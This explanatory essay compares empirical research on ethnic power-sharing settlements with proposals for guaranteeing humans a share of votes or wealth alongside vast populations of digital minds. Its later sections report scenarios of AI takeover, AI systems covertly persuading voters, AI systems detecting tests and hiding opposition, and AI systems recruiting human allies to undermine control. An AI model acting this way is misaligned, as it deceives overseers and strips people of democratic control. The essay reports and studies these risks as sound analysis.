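Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie did much of the early statistical work. In 2003, they compared 38 civil wars that had ended in negotiations between 1945 and 1998. They counted how many of four kinds of power (political, military, territorial and economic) each settlement divided. Peace was more likely to last when a settlement divided more of them. They compared settlements only with one another, so their result doesn't reflect differences between peaceful countries and countries that had just been at war. But enemies who trusted each other more may have agreed to share more, and would have been less likely to fight again anyway.

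Gates, Graham and colleagues (2016), in *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace*, used global data on new and recurring civil wars. They distinguished three kinds of power-sharing rules: inclusive (such as reserved seats and mandatory coalitions), dispersive (such as federalism) and constraining (such as civil liberties and independent courts). Only constraining rules reduced the risk of war overall. Inclusive rules reduced it only in societies that had recently had a civil war. Gates and colleagues argue that courts and civil liberties protect ordinary people from repression, while the other arrangements mainly benefit political leaders.

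This is discouraging for fixed shares, which are inclusive rules, but the selection problem could explain part of it. Strøm and colleagues found that constraining rules are comparatively rare in countries with current or recent civil wars and closely correlated with electoral democracy. Countries with independent courts may therefore have already been safer, in ways that statistical controls do not fully capture.

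Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017), in *Safeguarding Democracy*, found a similar pattern in the survival of democracies between 1975 and 2015. Constraining rules helped in general, while inclusive rules helped only after civil wars. This gives some support for using group guarantees to end a war, but less for keeping them once the danger has passed.

Agreements can also give posts to particular leaders without changing the institutions. *Peace for our time* examines agreements signed in Africa and Asia between 1989 and 2006. Personal posts were associated with fewer battle deaths involving armed groups outside the agreement, while structural rules made later rebellions more likely. One possible reason is that outsiders can hope to win a personal post later, but a rule that permanently divides an institution may leave nothing for them.

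The most recent study also supports less rigid arrangements. Uppsala University's *Why Some Power-Sharing Governments Sustain Peace* (2026) reports that peace lasted longer under associational power-sharing, in which multi-ethnic coalitions form within cross-ethnic party systems, than under the alternatives. Centripetal power-sharing, which rewards politicians for seeking votes outside their own group, was the least stable. The main weakness of the associational kind is tokenism, in which minority politicians hold office without much influence. Burundi's Tutsi members lack influence in this way even though the constitution guarantees their seats.

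### Written rules and actual governments

Bormann, Cederman and colleagues (2019), in *Power-sharing: Institutions, Behavior, and Peace*, asked whether formal rules change who governs, and whether that prevents war. Their data cover 4,104 country-years (one country in one year) from 1975 to 2009. Their index of inclusive rules covers reserved seats and executive posts, mandatory coalitions, mutual vetoes and requirements for a mixed army. They measured practice as the share of a country's politically relevant ethnic groups in its government, excluding token members.

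The rules made governments more inclusive. Each additional point on the index, which runs from about 0 to 7, was associated with a rise of 9 percentage points in the share of groups in government. More inclusive governments faced fewer rebellions by excluded groups but more wars between the groups in power. They did not clearly have fewer ethnic wars overall.

The estimates imply that, in a country with average risks, raising the share of groups in government from 30 to 60 per cent would lower the yearly chance of a rebellion by an excluded group from about 0.85 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The chance of war between governing groups would rise from about 0.4 per cent to 1 per cent. These figures are very uncertain, because the data contain only 35 wars against excluded groups and 15 between governing groups. Part of the increase follows from the definition, since a government drawn from one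 group cannot have a war between coalition partners.

Bormann and colleagues found little sign that power-sharing rules affected war except by changing who governed. Inclusive governments had much the same effects whether or not a rule required them. Switzerland, for example, has long had broad coalitions that its constitution does not prescribe. Formal promises also often fail to change practice. Earlier research by Jarstad and Nilsson, cited by Bormann and colleagues, found that parties carried out about 75 per cent of the political pacts in peace agreements, 55 per cent of the territorial ones and only 34.5 per cent of the military ones. A guaranteed share of the army, like the one Turkish Cypriots never received, is therefore the least likely kind to be put into practice.

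To deal with selection, Bormann and colleagues controlled for wealth, population, earlier wars and colonial history. They also argue that any remaining bias should make power-sharing look worse than it is, because countries adopt it when tensions are high. That argument is reasonable where tensions are high, but it does not cover countries whose leaders share power because they already get along.

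### Named groups and democracy

Juon and Bochsler (2022), in *The two faces of power-sharing*, tested the corporate and liberal forms separately in 138 multi-ethnic countries between 1945 and 2016. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on both forms, and each country's democracy from 0 to 1 by how free and fair its elections were. They then measured how democracy changed within each country as its constitution changed, which removes the effect of any permanent difference between countries.

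Moving from no liberal power-sharing to the fullest form was associated with a rise of 0.99 in the democracy score, while the same move on the corporate scale was associated with a fall of 0.34. Hardly any country moves that far. A more realistic change of 0.2 on either scale would mean a rise of about 0.2 in the score for the liberal form and a fall of 0.07 for the corporate form. On a second measure of democracy, adapted from the widely used Polity index, the liberal form still had a large positive effect, but the effect of the corporate form was too small to distinguish from zero.

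Juon and Bochsler used the power-sharing experience of neighbouring countries, foreign mediators and intervening armies as instrumental variables. South Africa, for example, had shared power itself before it mediated in Burundi. With this method, they estimated that the corporate form lowered the democracy score by 1.72, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. They accept that the instruments are too weak for exact estimates. When they instead matched similar countries with and without power-sharing, the corporate form had a positive effect on the Polity-based measure. The liberal form did better than the corporate form in every test, so that finding is fairly strong. The evidence that corporate power-sharing harms democracy is much weaker.

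Juon and Bochsler illustrate the difference with Nigeria, where a presidential candidate must win a quarter of the votes in at least two-thirds of the states. This rule encourages candidates to seek broad support without naming any ethnic group, and in 2015 the presidency passed peacefully to another party for the first time. In Lebanon, they argue, the quotas preserved a nominal democracy but entrenched patronage. Syrian troops were also in Lebanon for almost thirty years, so the comparison cannot show how much of the country's stagnation came from the quotas.

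In *The False Promise of Liberal Consociations*, Bogaards argues that scholars have overstated the advantages of liberal consociations and exaggerated the problems of corporate ones. Juon and Bochsler's results support him only on the second point.

### Groups without a guarantee

National averages can hide gains for one group and losses for another, so *Grievances, identity, and political opportunity* (Juon 2020) compared individual ethnic groups. Corporate power-sharing lowered the risk that the groups it included would take part in a civil war, but provoked backlashes from other groups. Liberal power-sharing caused less resentment and had little effect on the risk of war. Negotiators may therefore have to choose between a guarantee that reassures the groups most able to restart a war and a more open system that gives little reassurance to any group.

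Juon also used surveys of about 76,000 people who did not belong to their state's dominant group. In his simplest model, the odds that members of a group felt discriminated against were about 45 per cent lower when the group had the fullest corporate guarantee in central government. That estimate was imprecise and lost statistical significance once he accounted for what other groups had. People whose group had less than others tended to feel more discriminated against, especially in larger groups. His later article, *Inclusion, Recognition, and Inter-Group Comparisons* (2023), likewise argues that naming groups in a constitution does the most to ease their grievances but makes people compare their group's position with that of others.

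A group that grows under a fixed share could face the same problem, because its guarantee stays the same while its members come to think they deserve more. Juon's surveys do not test this directly, because they compare guarantees between groups rather than follow one group as it grows.

### Deadlock, corruption and hardened identities

Critics usually argue that few societies adopt consociation, that it produces deadlock and that it entrenches divisions. In her 2014 article, McCulloch attributes the low adoption mainly to the liberal form, and the deadlock and entrenched divisions mainly to the corporate form.

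McCulloch compares individual countries instead of using statistics, and later events complicate what she says about deadlock. She classes Northern Ireland as liberal and Belgium as corporate, but both have gone for long periods without a government. Deadlock seems to depend more on who can block a government than on whether the constitution names the groups.

The evidence that power-sharing hardens identities is also weaker than critics suggest. Juon expected corporate power-sharing to cause new conflicts in the long run by reinforcing ethnic divisions and giving groups the means to mobilise, but found only limited support for this. McCulloch points out that theorists have said little about how power-sharing can give way to ordinary politics once people no longer need it.

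Felix Haass and Martin Ottmann found in 2017 that power-sharing governments increased corruption in post-war countries, especially those with large incomes from natural resources. In 2012, Melani Cammett and Edmund Malesky linked closed-list proportional representation, in which people vote for a party instead of a candidate, to better public services and longer peace after civil wars. Neither study separates fixed group shares from other kinds of power-sharing, so they cannot show how much corruption quotas caused in a country such as Lebanon. In *Power-sharing and the quality of democracy* (2021), Bochsler and Juon studied 70 countries and found that power-sharing strengthens some parts of democracy at the expense of others.

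### How few cases have fixed shares

Researchers disagree about which countries are consociations. Bogaards cites a critic who counted 44 countries that leading supporters of the theory had at some point called consociations. Corporate power-sharing is much rarer. In Juon and Bochsler's data, only eleven countries ever scored above 0.5 on the corporate index: Belgium, Bosnia, Burundi, Comoros, Cyprus, Ethiopia, Kosovo, Lebanon, Sudan, Switzerland and Yugoslavia. Pakistan and Zimbabwe are not among them.

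These studies contain less evidence on fixed shares than their thousands of country-years suggest. Lebanon's 72 years of data come largely from one settlement, revised once. Its corporate score also stayed between 0.55 and 0.6, so it provides almost no information to a method that compares each country with itself over time. The countries that kept their shares longest therefore contribute least to the estimates. In Cyprus, the shared government collapsed in 1963, but the country has a high corporate score for every year from 1960 to 2016 because the index follows the written constitution.

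Even among these eleven countries, most provide no evidence of what happens when a share stays fixed while the population changes. In Belgium, the balance between language groups has barely changed since 1970, and Burundi does not record ethnicity in its censuses. Among the national settlements compared in earlier sections, only Lebanon and Zimbabwe combined a fixed share with a large fall in the protected group's share of the population, and neither fixed share lasted in its original form.

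Two cases are too few for a useful statistical estimate. Even if both shares had survived unchanged, a true failure rate of 78 per cent would still be plausible, because at that rate both would survive about 5 per cent of the time (0.22 × 0.22). If eleven out of eleven had survived, a failure rate of up to 24 per cent would be plausible by the same standard.

New cases are unlikely to settle the question soon. *The end of consociational power-sharing?* (2025) reports that although civil wars have proliferated around the world, no recent one has ended with a new consociation.

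## Proposals to guarantee humans a share of power alongside AI

No country lets an AI system vote, and no power-sharing settlement includes AI systems as one of its groups. A few writers have considered how humans could keep some power if AI systems gained political rights and outnumbered them. Some would limit the number of AI voters or the weight of their votes. Others would guarantee humans a share of the world's wealth, give AI systems property but no vote, or deny them any legal standing.

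### What equal votes would do

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider a society that includes digital minds, which are AI systems or emulated brains that might have experiences and interests of their own. They argue that because such minds would be easy to copy, if they had equal votes, the ones that multiplied quickly would form an enormous majority and control the government, including welfare payments and property law.

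Suppose 8 billion humans share a country with 800 billion digital minds. With equal votes, humans have about 1 per cent of the total. If the constitution reserves half of the votes for humans, each human vote has 100 times the weight of a digital mind's vote. The same formula gives a Lebanese Christian's vote a weight of about 2. The weight of a human vote doubles every time the number of digital minds doubles.

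The change could also be very fast. If there were 8 million digital voters at first and their number doubled every month, they would equal the human population after ten months. Seven months later, humans would have less than 1 per cent of the votes. By comparison, Lebanon's Christians probably took about eighty years to go from half the population to a third.

It is unclear how to count digital voters. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, point out that "one person, one vote" assumes separate people who are easy to count. An AI system might split into many identical copies before an election and merge them afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider the simplest rule, one vote for each running copy, and object that it would give most power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest.

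### Limiting the number of voters

Governments could keep votes equal if they limited how many digital minds anyone could create. Shulman and Bostrom defend such limits by imagining that humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They argue that societies would restrict the machine's use, because otherwise a few people could bankrupt any welfare system. They suggest that parents might have to post a bond large enough to support their children, or get one of a limited number of permits. If people would accept these rules for humans with such a machine, similar rules for digital minds need not be unfair.

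Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a chosen cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. If regulation limited digital voters to 800 million, for example, 8 billion humans would have 91 per cent of the votes without any special weighting. If a later government raised the limit to 8 billion, the human share would fall to half.

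If society limited the number of digital minds, it would lose much of what they could produce, while limiting only the number who can vote could leave most of them without a vote. Enforcement would also be intrusive, because a single hidden computer could house many illegal copies. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to monitor any hardware that could run digital minds, including privately owned computers. They suggest AI inspectors that report any crimes they find and then erase their memories of everything else.

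Commenters in *Ideas wanted*, a discussion that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute started on the forum LessWrong, doubted that limits on copying would work. One compared them to copyright law, which has not stopped people from copying software. The commenter expected either a huge majority of unlicensed copies without rights or an illegal underworld that the government would have to repress brutally.

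### Splitting a vote among copies

Another option is to allow copying but stop it from creating new votes. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who duplicates themselves might have to share their voting power with the duplicates. If a mind made 99 copies, it and each copy would have a hundredth of a vote. A commenter in *Ideas wanted* proposed the same rule, reasoning that if copies start with the same political opinions as the original, the political balance changes only when somebody changes their mind.

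The rule could favour humans far more than reserving half the votes for them would. Suppose 8 billion humans and 8 million digital minds start with one vote each, and the digital minds then copy themselves until there are 800 billion of them. Together they still have 8 million votes, or 0.1 per cent of the total. Each human's vote is then worth 100,000 times as much as a digital mind's, compared with 100 times if half the votes were reserved for humans.

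Vote-splitting is therefore also a fixed share, although it is not defined in terms of humans or AI. It fixes the ratio of votes between the two groups at its level when digital minds first received votes. If 8 billion digital minds had received votes at the start, they would keep half of the total however much their number later changed.

The rule covers copies of existing voters but not new designs. When a company trains a new AI system from scratch, there is no existing vote to divide. Giving each new system a full vote would let companies get around the rule by making many slightly different systems, but giving it none would exclude every digital mind that is not descended from an existing voter.

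The version in *Ideas wanted* also applies to human children, which would be hard to accept. A couple with three children would eventually share two votes among five people, while a childless couple would keep one vote each. Another commenter preferred that each copy wait to vote until it had developed its own views, as children wait until they are 18. Others replied that designers could make copies that never change their views.

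A further difficulty is how to count the votes of minds that run faster than human ones. One commenter asked whether an emulated brain running at ten times human speed should have ten votes, since a four-year term of government would feel like forty years to it. Another objected that this would give more power to anyone rich enough to buy faster hardware.

### Reserving votes or a veto for humans

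The closest equivalent to Lebanon's parliament would be one with half of its seats reserved for humans. A constitution could also require laws to pass by a double majority of human and digital representatives. Humans could then block any law even with only 1 per cent of the seats, but digital minds could also block any law.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss giving humans a special political privilege and consider several ways to justify it, but they do not propose a particular share of votes or a veto. Some theories of justice base each party's share on its bargaining power, which would favour humans only while they were the stronger side. Other theories let communities favour their own members, as states do when they spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners. But such theories could also favour AI systems that had become part of the community by working as advisers, administrators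 or assistants.

They also ask whether favouring humans over digital minds with equal moral status would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They think some differences in treatment could be just, because some digital minds would differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's, and people might have different duties towards a mind built very differently from their own. This argument is weakest for an emulated human brain, which might differ from other people only in running on a computer. They think some privileges for existing humans could still be defensible as a practical compromise, and compare them to the protection societies give minorities that are expensive to support, including disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

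Shulman and Bostrom do not mention consociation, so comparing their problem to countries such as Lebanon is only an analogy. Mei and Broyde do use the term in writing about AI, in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), and trace the idea to the early modern jurist Johannes Althusius. But they want human communities, not AI systems, to share control over the government's use of AI. For example, a tribal government or a tenants' council could refuse to let an algorithm make decisions in its own area.

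### Reserving wealth instead of votes

Shulman and Bostrom expect that some digital minds, which they call super-beneficiaries, could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. They compare three ways of dividing all resources: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans.

They favour the last of these because it does well by two different standards. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being would consider it about 99.99 per cent as good as giving everything to super-beneficiaries. An ordinary human might consider it at least 90 per cent as good as giving everything to humans, because digital minds could make the economy many orders of magnitude larger. If total wealth grew a millionfold, for example, 0.01 per cent of it would be 100 times as much as everything humans own today.

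In their 2023 paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest three minimum levels for humanity and say the case weakens from the first to the third. The first is that everyone should have access to a "fantastically good life". The second is that each person should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, or 0.0008 per cent in total for 8 billion people. The third is that existing humanity should control a significant fraction of all resources and wealth, such as 10 per cent.

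The table compares these shares with shares of votes, again for 8 billion humans and 800 billion digital minds.

| Arrangement | Humans' total share | One human's share compared with one digital mind's |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 1% of votes | 1 |
| A third of votes reserved for humans | 33% of votes | 50 |
| Half of votes reserved for humans | 50% of votes | 100 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's compromise | 0.01% of resources | 0.01 |
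| Bostrom and Shulman's highest minimum | 10% of resources | 11 |

Digital minds would probably find it easier to accept humans having a share of wealth than a share of votes. Giving up 0.01 per cent of all resources would be a small loss to them, while a human veto could block decisions about the other 99.99 per cent. But if digital minds had a large majority of the votes, they could tax human property or abolish it. Shulman and Bostrom include property law among the things such a majority would control.

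Welfare payments for humans would be even less secure if digital minds had an equal claim to them. A basic income of 10,000 dollars a year for 8 billion humans would cost 80 trillion dollars. Dividing the same sum equally among those humans and 800 billion digital minds would give each about 99 dollars a year, which digital minds might be able to live on but humans could not. Payments based on need could also favour digital minds, since the money that supports one human for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

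### Property and contracts without votes

AI systems could also have private legal rights without any political ones. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), the researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could be useful, because the law could then hold them accountable. Companies already have these rights, although they aren't conscious and can't vote.

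The article explains that this might influence an AI system with its own goals, because the system would need money and computing power to pursue them, and a court could take those resources away as punishment. In terms of the bargaining model, property would give the AI system something to lose by fighting, which widens the range of settlements it would accept. However, AI Frontiers notes that nobody yet knows whether legal incentives would change how AI systems behave.

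Under this arrangement, humans would keep all of the votes, so no formula would be needed to divide them. But AI systems could turn wealth into political influence. AI Frontiers warns that a highly capable system might use property, contracts and control of companies to gain power at everyone else's expense, although it might also manage this without legal rights. The arrangement would therefore need strict limits on political spending and lobbying. Similarly, Bostrom and Shulman say that AI systems' freedom of speech may need limits, as campaign finance laws restrict billionaires and corporations.

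An AI Frontiers article suggests banning AI systems only from voting, as a narrower alternative to denying them all legal status. This would stop a company from creating large numbers of voters. The article also gives the counterargument that taking part in elections might teach AI systems human norms of civic duty. That seems a weak reason to risk losing control of elections, since AI systems could learn those norms in other ways.

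### One constitution or two

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar draw on the philosopher John Rawls, for whom a person in the political sense is someone who has a sense of justice and can form and pursue an idea of a good life. They argue that neither capacity requires consciousness, so an AI system without feelings could in principle be a person with valid claims on the state. They do not think any current system qualifies, but believe it may soon be possible to design one that does.

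Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject simply giving such systems the same rights as humans. Rawls assumed that people need to cooperate because they are roughly equal in power, vulnerable to one another and dependent on the same scarce resources. A system that can copy itself, survive indefinitely and live on electricity might not need to cooperate with humans. They therefore want new principles for a society with very different kinds of people.

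They leave open whether humans and artificial persons would share one constitution or live as two separate groups, with rules between them like those between nations. They also leave open whether a human could choose to live under the AI constitution, or an AI system under the human one.

Separate constitutions would remove the need to weigh human votes against AI votes, because each group would hold its own elections. This resembles the autonomy of Belgium's language communities more than the equal division of seats in the Belgian cabinet. But the two groups would still have to agree on anything they shared. Data centres need land and electricity, for example, so an AI government could not run its own affairs without affecting humans. Bostrom and Shulman also expect most future resources to lie in outer space. A society with access to those resources could grow so large that it could easily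 coerce a society without access, even if their constitutions gave them equal status.

### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI systems. According to AI Frontiers, lawmakers in twelve states have introduced such bills since 2022. Idaho passed the first in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Idaho's law was mainly a reaction to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature, and it also denies personhood to both.

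Tennessee's law excludes AI from the legal meanings of "human being", "life" and "natural person". It passed the state Senate by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reported that Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further and declare AI systems nonsentient.

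Supporters have practical as well as religious reasons. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* describes a concern that companies could avoid responsibility for harm by blaming an AI system with its own legal identity. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also cite a 2026 declaration, endorsed by a wide range of organisations, that opposes AI personhood and states that developers should not design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood". Following that rule would prevent the conflict over votes, but only if every developer complied.

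The laws change little for now, since AI systems had no such rights before. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood. That leaves all votes with humans, but a later legislature could repeal an ordinary law. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would also object that a legislature cannot decide who deserves respect as a person. They argue that if an AI system had the capacities that make humans persons, people would owe it respect whatever the law said.

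An AI system can also have power without legal standing. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems already function as a centre of power alongside the people, the state and businesses, because they screen job applicants, decide on loans and control what information people see. It proposes checks and balances among all four, without treating AI systems as persons. A ban on AI voting would not affect this influence.

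### Who would enforce the settlement

Any guarantee for humans would have to bind digital minds that might later be far more numerous and capable than the humans it protected. Shulman and Bostrom consider this harder than finding a division good for both sides. They expect that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than humans, which could also speed up politics. If a society that had a revolution every 200 years ran 1,000 times faster, it would have one about every 73 days, and a settlement protecting humans would have to survive hundreds of revolutions in a single human lifetime.

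Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that have good lives and want to uphold the settlement. These minds would vote to keep the humans' share and would design later generations to want the same. The settlement would then last because most of the stronger group supported it, even if humans could no longer defend it.

This plan also depends on controlling who can create digital minds. Suppose 640 billion digital minds support the settlement and 160 billion do not. If the opponents double every month while the number of supporters stays the same, the two sides are equal in number after two months. After three months, the opponents have two-thirds of the digital votes, which might be enough to amend the constitution.

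It also raises the question of whether consent means anything if someone designed the mind to give it. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to genetically engineering children to hold particular values, which many people would find wrong. They say the cases differ because a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to leave alone. Engineered desires might also conflict with a human's deeper ones and cause suffering, while a digital mind could be free of such conflict. But in their later paper, they warn that informed consent cannot reliably protect AI systems when someone has engineered it.

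Bostrom and Shulman's 2023 paper also describes "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement. Copies of the same bot could enforce a constitution indefinitely without changing their goals, as long as nobody tampered with them. This would address the commitment problem that makes a growing majority's promises hard to believe. Bostrom and Shulman say such a bot would need at least human-level intelligence for many purposes.

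Both sides would also have to trust the bot. They could build it together, but this fails if one side cannot detect a flaw the other has hidden in it. The less skilled side could also design the bot and let the more skilled side inspect it, but this fails if the less skilled side cannot build a capable enough bot. In a treaty between humans and more capable AI systems, humans would probably be the less skilled side in both cases. They would have a better chance if they built the bot early, before AI systems became much more capable than humans, but it would then have to remain effective against systems that kept improving.

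A treaty bot could also keep enforcing an agreement after both parties had come to regret it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such agreements could last indefinitely. The designers could let the bot accept any change that both humans and digital minds approved. The bot would then have to judge whether humans had freely agreed, and Bostrom and Shulman think powerful AI systems might be able to persuade humans easily.

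## How far the human cases apply to AI populations

Any lessons for AI from Lebanon, Bosnia or Burundi are inferences from those countries' history, from philosophical work on copying, consent and discrimination among digital minds, and from experiments measuring how well AI systems persuade people. The comparison is strong on some points, such as who really controls a reserved seat, but weak on others, such as who would enforce the settlement.

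### Counting voters and defining humans

A fixed share would remove the main problem with equal votes. If humans always have half of the seats, creating more digital voters doesn't reduce their share. Guaranteeing that half also requires no count of AI systems, just as Lebanon has kept its equal halves without a census. This is useful because, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out, there may be no correct count. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one.

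But a group can still gain seats within the digital half by making more copies. Suppose a parliament reserves 50 of its 100 seats for humans and divides the rest between two companies' AI systems in proportion to their numbers. With 400 billion systems each, the two groups get 25 seats each. If one company quadruples its systems to 1,600 billion, they get 40 seats and need only 11 of the 50 human members for a majority. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies may have some rights collectively, for example over intellectual property. Giving each family of copies one collective vote would remove this reason to make more of them.

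The law would still have to define a human. For nearly everyone alive today, this is easier than deciding who is a Croat or a Dutch speaker, because biology is harder to fake than a declaration. The difficult cases are people who change what they are, for example by becoming emulated brains, which Bostrom and Shulman think a human could survive. Such a person would have a strong claim to still count as human, but would be as easy to copy as any other software. If one uploaded voter doubled every month and each copy had a full vote, the copies would outnumber 8 billion other humans in 33 months.

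Excluding uploads would protect the roll, but people would lose their votes by moving from neurons to chips. A better rule would keep them on the roll and divide each person's single vote among that person's copies. Even then, some minds, such as one that combined an uploaded human with an AI system, would fit neither category and would be in much the same position as Bosnia's Others.

A biological human may also let an AI system decide how to vote. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* argues that elections give representatives only coarse signals about what citizens want, which a personal AI proxy might improve on. But if a billion people let the same system choose for them, officials would count a billion human votes for one system's choice. The state could hardly prevent this. Officials can check that a voter is human, but a secret ballot hides how the voter decided,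 and people have long been free to follow the advice of a party or a priest.

### Who would control the human seats

Željko Komšić won Bosnia's Croat seat largely with Bosniak votes, because both groups vote on a common roll. If 8 billion humans and 800 billion digital minds shared a common roll, just over 1 per cent of the digital voters could outvote all the humans combined and choose all the human members. The Brussels rule, which lets voters pick either language group without any check, would have the same result. Human seats would therefore need a separate roll from the start.

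A separate roll stops AI systems from voting for human members, but they can still try to persuade the human voters. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot they had already used for a month. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted support for a payment of 1,500 dollars a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. In another group, a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly shifted support by 21 points.

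The stealthy chatbot mostly lacked opportunities to persuade. Forty per cent of its users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into a political argument. Elections may be different, because voters have a reason to ask about candidates. If one human voter in ten had a conversation as persuasive as those with the open chatbot, and every system argued for the same side, the result would move by about 2 points, enough to decide a close race.

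Other experiments suggest that conversation is highly persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that talking with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a message it had written, and that more than a third of the effect remained a month later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour as well as opinion. In ordinary elections, rival AI systems might argue for opposite sides and partly cancel each other out. They would be less likely to do so over whether humans should keep their share of power if all the systems stood to gain from reducing it.

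Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people could use "guardian AIs" when dealing with highly persuasive systems, and that governments could restrict such systems until better defences exist. But a guardian that filtered what voters heard would have a lot of influence over how they voted.

Burundi's ruling party chose the Tutsi members of parliament itself, so it did not have to persuade Tutsi voters, and members who defied it lost their seats. Human members could become similarly dependent on AI systems if those systems financed their campaigns and drafted their bills. A constitution could let only humans fund candidates for human seats, and let members who left their party keep their seats. Neither rule would stop members from following AI advice, especially if it was usually better than advice from people.

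The voting rule determines how many human members AI systems would have to win over. In a chamber of 100 with equal halves, a united AI bloc needs only one human vote to pass a bill by simple majority, but 26 of the 50 human votes under a double majority. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in a November 2026 lecture that an AI system trying to undermine human control could recruit human allies or play humans with conflicting goals off against each other (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

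Separate rolls also have serious drawbacks. Zimbabwe's white candidates had no reason to seek black support, and human candidates who needed only human votes might compete to be the most hostile to AI. Turkish Cypriot members used their independence to block taxes, which gave Greek Cypriots a motive to end the arrangement. On a common roll, however, a group that made up 1 per cent of the voters would have almost no say over who filled its own seats.

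### What would hold the stronger side to the bargain

In the bargaining model, the largest share that AI systems would let humans keep equals the humans' chance of winning a fight plus the fraction of everything at stake that the AI systems would lose from the fighting itself. As the humans' chance of winning falls towards zero, the share they keep falls towards that fraction, which is 0.1 in the table.

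| Humans' chance of winning | Largest human share that holds | Largest share if a guarantor adds a penalty of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Humans with no chance of winning could keep half of the power only if AI systems would lose at least half of everything at stake by breaking the settlement. They could keep 0.01 per cent of all resources, the share in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, if AI systems would lose just over a ten-thousandth of what is at stake by breaking it. Under the model, humans who cannot defend themselves could more easily keep a tiny share of a very large economy than a veto.

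AI systems would probably lose a lot by fighting humans while they depend on people to run power stations and make chips. They would lose less as machines took over that work. Bostrom and Shulman also point out that a group of AI systems with a common goal might not care about individual casualties. Losses that would deter a human government might not deter such a group.

Christiano thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that by this he means AI systems would "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. In the model, this corresponds to humans having a close to zero chance of winning. If he is right, humans could lose their bargaining power before anyone had negotiated a share for them.

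The outside guarantors in Cyprus, Bosnia and Lebanon were foreign states or alliances with their own armies, and humanity as a whole has no such guarantor. Division among AI systems might be the nearest substitute. In Lebanon, competition between Sunni and Shia parties has probably helped to preserve Christians' half of the seats in parliament. Rival groups of AI systems might seek human allies, and might avoid renegotiating the human share because their own shares would then be open to renegotiation too. This protection would end if one group defeated the others or if the groups agreed to divide the human share among themselves.

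Shulman and Bostrom's plan to create a majority of digital minds that support the settlement would change what the stronger side wants. A majority that valued the human share would lose something by taking it away, even if humans were powerless. But *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) raises moral objections that also cast doubt on how long such support would last. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, an AI system modelled on a human brain, whose developers cannot install her values directly and must shape them through long training. They argue that she should have the chance to reflect on her values and change them. They also doubt that she could validly consent to the training, because the training that produced her consent would have to begin before she gave it.

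Some digital minds might stop supporting the human share if they had that freedom to reflect, but without it the settlement would depend on denying them freedom of thought. Humans would also struggle to check whether the support was real. Gibbs reported that Christiano said in another of his lectures that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour. A system that opposed the settlement would have a strong reason to hide its opposition during a test.

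Treaty bots, the AI systems that Bostrom and Shulman imagine enforcing agreements, would be closer to an outside guarantor. They could have an advantage over the guarantors of Cyprus, two of which were patrons of the rival communities. Bostrom and Shulman also think neutral AI systems could help settle disputes over whether someone has broken a treaty. With the costs in the table, however, a bot would have to threaten a penalty of 0.4 to preserve a half share for humans with no strength of their own, and an enforcer that powerful could itself seize power. To prevent coups, Bostrom and Shulman want several parties to control AI security forces jointly. But if each party could stop the force from acting, a party that broke the settlement could block its own punishment.

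### Speed, scale and deadlock

Population shares in the human cases changed over years or decades. The highest relative vote weight in any of them is about 30, for Burundi's Twa senators, while humans with half of the seats among 800 billion digital minds would have a weight of 100. The Twa and white Zimbabwean seats also gave their holders very little power over ordinary laws, which is probably one reason the majority tolerated them. There is therefore no historical example of a group that had a share so far out of proportion to its population and also held a strong veto.

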